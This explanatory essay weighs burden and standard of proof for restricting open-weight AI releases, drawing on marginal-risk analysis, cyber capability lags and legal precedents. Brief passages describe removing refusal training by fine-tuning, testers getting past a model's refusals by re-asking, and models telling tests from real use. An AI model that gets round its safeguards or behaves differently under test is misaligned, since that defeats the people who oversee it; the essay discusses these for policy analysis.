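# Burden of proof and standards of evidence in judging the risks of open-weight AI models

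## What open-weight release is and what has to be decided

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models, and researchers and companies around the world build on them. Governments and some developers worry that these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Most of the harm they fear has not happened, and nobody can take back a model once it is published. The argument about open weights is therefore largely about who has to show what before a developer publishes a model or a government blocks its release, and how strong the evidence has to be.

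### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output, so having a copy of the file amounts to having the model.

Most people use AI models without downloading the weights. They type into ChatGPT or Claude, which sends the text to the company's computers and returns an answer. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a machine they choose, and the developer doesn't see what they type or how the model responds. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. But people can rent such machines by the hour, and some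 small models that imitate larger ones run on a personal computer.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. At one end is a model that no outsider can use. Next come models that the public can use through an app, models that programmers can call from their own software, and models that customers can adapt through the company's service. All of these count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. Models with downloadable weights come next, and at the far end the developer also publishes the training data and code, without restrictions on use. Only that last arrangement resembles open-source software in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable "open" releases, none of which came with the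 information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What the developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the controls that a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. A company that hosts its own model can watch requests for signs of misuse, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) and ban users. It can also withdraw the model altogether, whereas a developer that has released the weights can delete only its own copy.

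Safeguards built into a model are released along with its weights, but they seldom last. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the forbidden behaviour. Even that is not always necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model, because its publisher can offer a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

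Developers are working on safeguards that would survive modification. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. OpenAI used such techniques in its gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how well these methods will withstand determined attackers.

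The loss of control is also not quite total in practice. Many users of the largest models must rent hardware from cloud providers, which can close their accounts. This check doesn't apply to models small enough to run on a laptop, or to attackers who own the hardware they need.

### Threat models, baselines, uplift and marginal risk

The harm from losing these controls depends on who wants to misuse a model and what they could do without it. Attempts to estimate that harm usually rely on four terms.

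A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. In computer security, for example, it might describe a small criminal gang that uses a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. Writing out the steps shows where someone can still interrupt them. Email providers, for instance, scan incoming messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A foreign intelligence service needs a separate threat model because it already employs skilled hackers and may gain less from a model it can download for free.

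The *baseline* is the set of models and tools that people already have. For someone seeking information about a dangerous pathogen, it includes search engines and published papers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that left out the baseline. In October 2023 a group at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from open models about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and concluded that society needed to avoid the spread of model weights. The group had not checked how much of this information was on the internet.

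RAND, a policy research institute, and OpenAI then measured *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model and the internet, and 20 of 100 complete it with the internet alone, the uplift is ten percentage points. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. These results do not prove that the uplift was zero, and they covered only the models of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

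*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It is a difference between two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Uplift is only one input to this quantity. A model that finds flaws in software might give a novice attacker a lot of uplift yet add little risk, because an equally good model is already on the internet or because defenders use the new one to repair the flaws first. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk through automated flaw-finding but considerable risk through fake sexual images of real people, against which good defences are hard to build. They also warned that low marginal risk at the time did not guarantee the same for later models. The warning was apt, because by September 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could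 build complete cyber exploits on its own.

The definition looks neutral, but a good deal turns on what goes into the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal where an open model merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Is a closed model accessible in that sense? An attacker can use one, but only under the company's eye and until the company bans the account. Price matters as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5, against an estimated 28 cents for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A releaser who compares abilities alone will therefore tend to find less marginal risk than a restrictor who also counts anonymity and cost. (A releaser is whoever publishes the weights or argues for publishing them; a restrictor is whoever would prevent, delay or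 place conditions on publication.)

The baseline also shifts, because each public model becomes part of what people already have and makes the next release look modest by comparison. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, every step may seem tolerable, yet together they raise it by about 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues make the same objection to judging releases one at a time. A series of defensible decisions can therefore lead to a total increase that nobody approved. Marginal risk may still be the right measure for a single decision, since refusing one release cannot undo the previous nine.

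Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so people often argue about marginal risk without an estimate of it.

### Who decides what

"Should this model be open?" can refer to three separate decisions, which belong to different people.

The developer makes the first decision, whether to publish the weights, and usually knows the most about the model. Besides publishing or withholding them, it can give auditors full access before release, or release the model to progressively larger groups. Developers of models with similar abilities have chosen differently. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected defenders of important software. A few months later Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3.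 In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) criticised that release for its weak safeguards, but granted that the model's abilities can also help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu.

A government decides whether to forbid publication, leave it alone, or attach conditions such as more rigorous testing before release. It can also exempt open models from duties that closed ones bear, such as reporting to a regulator. In the United States, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but as of August it reportedly did not extend to open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on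 capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Any national rule has limited reach because models are also published abroad. Several of the strongest open models come from China, and people could still download them if a law stopped American developers from publishing.

A host decides whether to distribute the files. Hugging Face and GitHub, websites where many people download models, can prohibit models modified for harmful purposes in their terms of service and can take copies down. This hinders casual misusers but does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy elsewhere, so a host's refusal matters most before a model has spread.

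These decisions call for different evidence. A developer can still run more tests before it releases the weights. A legislature writes rules for models that do not exist yet, and a hosting platform often judges a file that thousands of people may already have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The performance gap between open and closed models determines how much a new open release adds to the baseline and how long defenders have to prepare. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open model that performs about as well.

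In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. The 7-month figure came from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack unaided. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence of the lag's size because it has fewer of them. The true lag may also be slightly shorter, because the testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance.

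The estimate has held up since. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as a closed model from June. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a figure at the upper end of AISI's estimate, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

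The lag is shorter on general ability. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months from January to May 2026. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives about three months for October 2025, so this series does not show the narrowing that AISI saw on cyber tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open model was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

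Measuring a lag in months can hide a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was a few months behind the most capable American models, but the US standards agency NIST reported that it reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step attack, while the American models reached step 28.5.

Because of the lag, people have usually been using a closed model of similar strength for some months by the time an open model reaches a given level, and both sides can argue from its record. But that record comes from a model with monitoring and safeguards, and the question about the open model is what people will do without them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may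 leave the public exposed to serious harm. A developer deciding whether to publish a model faces a similar problem when the evidence is inconclusive. If the model stays closed, researchers and businesses may lose a useful tool that would have done no harm, and if the developer publishes it, other people bear the risk that it is dangerous. Someone therefore has to decide who should bear the loss when neither side can prove its case.

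## Burden of proof, standard of proof and default

Lawyers distinguish several things that "burden of proof" can mean. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring forward evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if they fail. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, and the *default* is what happens when neither side has met its burden. People arguing about open-weight models often fail to separate these. Someone who puts the burden on the developer may mean only that it should test the model and report the results, or may be making the much stronger demand that the weights stay private until the developer has convinced a regulator that the model is safe.

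### How the burdens come apart

Opposing parties can bear the two burdens on the same question. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) gives the example of self-defence in a criminal trial. A defendant who pleads it must produce some evidence, such as a witness who saw the victim attack with a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence.

If a defendant pleads self-defence and the prosecution calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away, the defence has to respond or risk losing. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, follows other legal theorists in calling this a *tactical* burden, which moves back and forth as each side makes its case. Macagno and Walton (2012) point out that the law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, whereas the tactical burden depends on how the argument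 is going. Developers of open models often face a purely tactical burden. When a government institute reports that a model can carry out a cyberattack, its developer has good reason to reply, even if no law requires it and the model can stay online regardless.

The default matters most when evidence is missing. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes a customer who claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she left it there. If the cleaner had been required to prove that she did not, she would have won with the same lack of evidence.

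A *presumption* is a rule that lets people treat something as true until someone gives evidence against it. Courts may presume, for instance, that a person who vanished more than seven years ago is dead. Some presumptions depend more on how harmful a mistake would be than on what is likely. In another of Walton's examples, a pilot with no evidence of further turbulence still tells passengers to fasten their seat belts, because an unnecessary announcement is a small nuisance, while failing to make a needed one could lead to injuries.

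The philosopher Bodlović sees a problem with this example. If high stakes are enough to support a presumption, perhaps no evidence can defeat it. The pilot's presumption did little harm because it lasted only a few minutes. A presumption that powerful open models are dangerous could last for years. Anyone who proposes one needs to explain what a developer could show to rebut it, because without that explanation the presumption amounts to a ban.

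### The courts' three standards

Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, set out the three standards of proof that American courts use. In an ordinary dispute about money, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called *preponderance of the evidence*. The two sides share the risk of a mistaken verdict about equally. In a criminal trial the state must prove guilt *beyond a reasonable doubt*, so society bears almost all of that risk. *Clear and convincing evidence* lies in between, and courts use it in cases such as fraud and deportation.

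The case required a prediction about whether Frank Addington would be dangerous. His mother had asked Texas to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because a person wrongly confined loses far more than the state does if it wrongly lets someone go. It also held that the criminal standard was too high. Chief Justice Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous, given how uncertain psychiatric diagnosis is. Doctors and relatives would also have continuing opportunities to notice and correct a wrongful commitment. The Court therefore required a standard between the two.

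Its reasons are useful for thinking about AI, although a company barred from publishing a model's weights loses much less than a person locked in a hospital. Nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a stranger will use a particular model in an attack. A government that insisted on such proof would in effect never restrict a model before it caused harm. Burger's point about correction also matters, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but nobody can recall published weights.

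### A threshold for restriction

A simple calculation shows how the cost of mistakes determines the standard. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit *B* whether or not the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model also adds harm *H*. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, and count the result of keeping it private as zero. With *B* = 2 and *H* = 100, in whatever units one likes, the four possible outcomes are:

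| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | +2 | 2 − 100 = −98 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 |

On average, publishing is worth *B* − *pH*. Restriction is better when this is negative:

*p* > *B*/*H*

Here the threshold is 2/100, or 2 percent. Publishing gains 1 unit on average if the probability of danger is 1 percent, and loses 3 if it is 5 percent.

The same arithmetic also explains the courts' standards. The threshold for restricting a model is the harm of wrongly restricting it divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly publishing it, here 2/(2 + 98), or 2 percent. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The same principle can therefore justify both requiring near-certainty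 before a court sends someone to prison and restricting a model that is very probably harmless.

It also gives some support to the pilot's announcement in Walton's example. Walton suggests that weighing outcomes by their probabilities might favour making no announcement, and that the presumption for safety should prevail anyway. But if injuries from turbulence are 10,000 times as bad as the nuisance of wearing a seat belt, the calculation itself favours an announcement whenever the chance of turbulence exceeds 1 in 10,000.

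Both *B* and *H* have to be marginal quantities. If the developer could offer the model through a hosted service instead, *B* is only the extra benefit of open weights, and *H* is only the extra harm. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, restriction prevents six months of harm and gives up six months of benefit. That lowers the stakes, but the threshold stays the same if *B* and *H* shrink in proportion. The formula leaves out the value of waiting for more information, which can be large when one of the choices is irreversible.

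The greater difficulty is that nobody knows *H* precisely. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 0.2 percent, and if it is 10, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to publish, because they assume different amounts of harm.

Agreeing on a threshold does not determine who must produce the evidence. Two governments might both accept a 2 percent probability of danger, but one might allow publication unless its officials show that the probability is higher, while the other forbids publication unless the developer shows that it is lower. If nobody has tested the model, the first government allows publication and the second does not. The same happens if tests put the probability between 0.5 and 5 percent.

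An official deciding alone can manage without a default by comparing even a rough estimate with 2 percent, as a decision theorist might recommend. This approach is less help to a committee whose members start from 0.1 percent and 10 percent and have no data that would bring them together, so the default determines whose estimate prevails.

Who should produce evidence usually depends on practical considerations, such as who has access to the model and who can test it most cheaply. Before release, that is normally the developer. Incentives matter too, because a developer that is free to publish an untested model has little reason to run a test that might prevent its release.

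### Inductive risk

The consequences of error also matter to the scientists who supply the evidence. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes a value judgment. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Most people would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, to use Rudner's examples. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

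Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He pointed out that the same finding can matter to several decisions with different stakes. A batch of vaccine, for example, might go to children or to animals, and no single level of proof suits both. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 3 percent has still accepted the claim that the evidence supports 3 percent and not 1 or 10.

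In 2000 Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument by showing how early in research such judgments occur. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours reduces the number of missed cancers but raises more false alarms. These choices affect the data before a statistician calculates a probability.

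People who test AI models make similar choices about whether a partly correct set of instructions counts as a success, how many attempts the model gets, and how hard to try to bring out its best performance. A tester who worries about missing a dangerous model will choose differently from one who worries about blocking a useful one, so the two may report different abilities for the same model.

In later work, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. This was her answer to the obvious objection that giving values a role lets scientists find whatever they would like to be true. Jeffrey's advice also remains useful, even if nobody can follow it completely. Testers can publish the score under both a lenient and a strict definition of success, so that the people responsible for the decision can choose which error they would rather risk.

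### Drug approval

American drug law shows how a government can change the default without changing who produces the evidence. After the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time, normally within 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the company could sell the drug.

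That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. When a company applied to sell it in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Since then the FDA has had to approve a drug before it goes on sale, so a drug stays off the market if the data are missing. The company must also provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that the drug works.

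The rule for trials is more permissive. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency stops it. The strict default for sales is easier to accept because trials can supply the missing evidence. Still, some patients suffer or die while they wait for a drug that turns out to be good, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one.

Open-weight models have no close equivalent of a clinical trial. A drug trial measures what happens to the people who take the drug, whereas a model's danger may depend on one hostile user among millions. A developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and watch what people do, but this only shows how they behave when monitored.

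### The Benzene decision

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an attempt by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to put the burden of proof on industry. OSHA had cut the permitted level of benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million to 1 in workplace air. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

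OSHA had no direct evidence of leukaemia deaths at 10 parts per million. One study had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 people over 25 years, but their exposure had been higher. An industry witness calculated that exposure at the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA declined to rely on that figure, arguing that no level was safe and it therefore had to choose the most protective limit.

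The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, although a fourth, Justice Powell, agreed that OSHA first had to find a significant risk.

Stevens's test covers both how large a risk must be and how confident the agency must be that it is that large. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, Stevens wrote, but a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal. OSHA could therefore regulate a one-in-a-thousand risk to workers, provided the risk was more likely than not to be that high. Similarly, a government might have to show only that a model's release probably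 adds more than some small chance of a major attack, not that an attack is probable.

Justice Marshall, who dissented, feared that agencies with poor data would have to wait for deaths or else "deceive the public" with a meaningless finding of significance. Stevens answered that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk. He said the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also monitor workers exposed to lower levels and tighten the limit if it proved too high.

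OSHA's *Identification, Classification and Regulation of Potential Occupational Carcinogens; Conforming Deletions* (1981) revised the agency's general policy on carcinogens to match the ruling. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time with more data and analysis, and the limit stood. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new level, ten times the risk in Stevens's example. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* describes the evidence available in 1978 as "strong but incomplete", and because it was incomplete, the old limit stayed in force for nine more years.

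OSHA had tentatively listed 269 substances as proven carcinogens, and its proposed policy would have required the lowest feasible exposure to each, with little chance for employers to argue that existing levels were safe. Benzene turned out to deserve the stricter limit, but that does not show how many of the others did, so it does not establish that the agency's original presumption was right. The Court also did not hold that regulators must always bear the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress had deliberately required pesticide manufacturers to prove their products safe, and had not done the same for employers in the workplace law.

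### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

A regulator that bears the burden of proof may struggle to get the evidence it needs, as happened in US chemicals law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let some 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it presented an unreasonable risk. To order a company to test one, the agency generally had to have evidence already that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

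A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but did not have to test it first. If the agency took no action, production could begin. Only about 15 percent of the notices included any health or safety test data, according to the same audit. Companies had little reason to do more testing, since a test could reveal a problem and a lack of tests seldom stopped production.

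The EPA could lose in court even with a great deal of evidence. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of its ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, after the agency had worked on the rule for ten years. One reason was that the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before production starts, and it can order tests more easily. Companies still have no general duty to test a new chemical before they notify the agency, but if the EPA lacks the information to judge the risk, it must impose restrictions.

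The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply safety information, with more required for larger quantities. The principle is "no data, no market", and it applies to old substances as well as new ones.

Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies bear the burden of production for most substances, but the authorities normally bear the burden of persuasion. To ban or limit a registered substance, they have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion shifts to companies for a shorter list of especially hazardous substances. A company must get permission for each use of these by showing either that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

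A duty to supply data does not ensure that the data are good. When a company registers a substance, the European Chemicals Agency first checks that the file is complete, without assessing the quality of the data. The agency originally had to examine only 5 percent of files more closely, so a company could meet its burden of production with poor studies. A law that only required developers to submit test results for open-weight models would have the same problem unless someone had the skill and authority to reject bad tests.

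### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which arises because AI's abilities change faster than researchers can study their effects. Bengio (2025) gave an example in a late note to the first *International AI Safety Report*. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out the next month. In between, OpenAI announced o3, a model that made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio wrote that no information existed to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

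More research will help with some risks sooner than others. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence on dangers from future AI abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing has also become less reliable in one respect, because models now distinguish a test from real use more often.

Waiting for evidence is a decision whose effect depends on the default. Developers can go on publishing models while a legislature waits, but the weights stay private if a developer waits. Two people who recommend waiting for better evidence may therefore be recommending opposite outcomes.

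Hindsight is also a poor guide to whether someone acted too early or too late. Suppose, as before, that each model brings a benefit of 2 and a dangerous one does harm of 100, and that one model in 20 is dangerous but nobody can tell which. Publishing all 20 brings benefits of 40 and harm of 100, so restricting them all is better, although 19 of the restrictions will prove needless. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, publishing all 100 brings benefits of 200 and harm of 100, so publication is better even though one model will cause a disaster.

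When tests are inconclusive, companies that host their own models can sometimes release them with added safeguards, as several did in 2025. Safeguards offer much less protection once the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them is much closer to having only two options, releasing the model or withholding it.

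## The argument that restrictors must show high risk

Many technology companies and some researchers hold that open-weight models should stay legal unless a government can show that they are dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

- A developer may publish a model unless someone shows that publication would do unacceptable harm.
- Only marginal risk counts.
- The costs of restriction are certain, while the harms it would prevent are conjectural.
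- Governments do not ban general-purpose technologies because some people might misuse them.

If all this is right, a government that wants to restrict a model needs strong evidence that the model would add a great deal of risk.

Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow and former head of public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, made this argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Industry adopted it the following summer, when American officials were considering limits on Chinese models. The release of Kimi K3 prompted this, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's online copy had more than 270 signatories, including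 Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They did not specify what evidence would be enough for a restriction to no longer be premature. Shepard (2026) pointed out that some signatories stand to gain, since wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips.

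### A presumption in favour of release

Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The usual reason for such a presumption is that governments owe people a justification for forbidding something, whereas people do not have to justify everything they do.

That reasoning is most convincing when the person who takes a risk also bears it. A developer that publishes a dangerous model exposes strangers to the risk, and legislatures have already reversed the presumption for products such as drugs and pesticides. Supporters of release can reply that an attack requires someone else to commit a crime, which other people may be able to stop. Brooks mentions banks that block payments, security companies that fix software flaws, and suppliers who control the ingredients of weapons.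 The strength of this reply depends on how well those defences work, including whether suppliers actually screen their customers.

Brooks's rule also requires the government to prove that cheaper measures would fail. This can be hard to prove, as the EPA found with asbestos. It seems fairer to require this proof only for alternatives that someone could put in place before the harm occurs.

The presumption limits governments but does not require a company to publish anything. Brooks criticised OpenAI and Meta for citing uncertain risks to justify holding back their most capable models, but neither company needed proof of danger to keep its weights private.

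### Counting only marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that to show that open models add risk, researchers need to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily people could build new defences, and state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies, on threats ranging from phishing to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

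Kapoor and colleagues concluded from this that the six studies did not show that open models increased the danger to society, though the studies were not necessarily wrong. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further later that year, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote him as one of several people whose demands for evidence they consider too strict.

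Under Casado's rule, a lack of evidence always favours release. Few evaluators compare a model with a baseline, so a restrictor could lose simply because nobody had made the comparison. The comparison is often feasible, though. RAND and OpenAI both compared language models with the internet within about four months of the MIT study, which had not done so. Expecting a restrictor to use a baseline is reasonable, but expecting a full understanding of marginal risk before any regulation is much less so. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that even a good comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm people could do with the model later.

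People who reject the rest of the argument often accept this premise. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but to measure it against the risk that society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release, because each comparison shows the total increase in risk so far.

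The premise also applies to benefits. The signatories of the July letter described the economic benefits of open models in general, such as lower costs for new companies and customers' control over their own data. Those benefits are a strong reason not to ban open models as a class, but a much weaker reason not to restrict one additional model, because its users may already have a similar one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

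### Certain costs and conjectural harms

A restriction does some harm from the day it takes effect, even if the attack it guards against would never have happened. Brooks argues that keeping the best models closed would force small businesses and public agencies to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The July signatories add that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

The size of these costs is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues, who favour openness in many respects, called the size of its economic benefits "largely undocumented". If customers choose models mainly for their quality, openness may matter less than its supporters expect. Brooks points out that developers have shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These counts show that people use the freedom to adapt models, but they don't measure how much people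 benefit from it.

The certain losses from restriction can also be smaller than the uncertain harm it might prevent. As the earlier threshold calculation showed, restriction can be the better choice even when that harm will probably never happen.

Brooks answers this kind of calculation by arguing that risk depends on confidence in an estimate as well as on the probability and size of the harm. He argues that restrictions need evidence that meets "a minimum threshold of confidence". He cites the first *International AI Safety Report*, which described wide disagreement among experts about loss of control over AI and called the real-world effect of AI on biological attacks unclear.

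Low confidence may not be a good reason to favour release. Suppose an official thinks that a model's probability of being dangerous is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and considers the two equally likely. The average is about 5 percent, well above the 2 percent threshold in the earlier example, so restriction has the better expected result. But the official is only 50 percent confident that the probability exceeds 2 percent, so a rule that required more confidence would permit release, with an average loss of about 3.

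Confidence still matters in other ways. If speculative estimates tend to exaggerate danger, the official should reduce them. If better evidence will arrive soon, it may be worth waiting for. But these are reasons to adjust the estimate or the timing, and the official can weigh them against the harm that might occur in the meantime. Brooks does not specify how much confidence a government would need.

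The evidence also changes quickly. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". Two months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had collected warnings from AI companies. OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had found that one of its models might soon significantly help with serious cyberattacks. These findings were about what closed models could do, not reports of attacks, but they already made "negligible" doubtful. The word no longer fits open models in cybersecurity, since GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits.

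A stricter version of the premise would count only harm that has already happened. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the state AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and colleagues interpreted such evidence broadly, arguing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They also noted that ExxonMobil's researchers had predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

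Both examples support using prediction, but they rest on well-understood physics. A forecast that someone will use a model to make a weapon also depends on how criminals and defenders behave, so it deserves less confidence than a temperature forecast.

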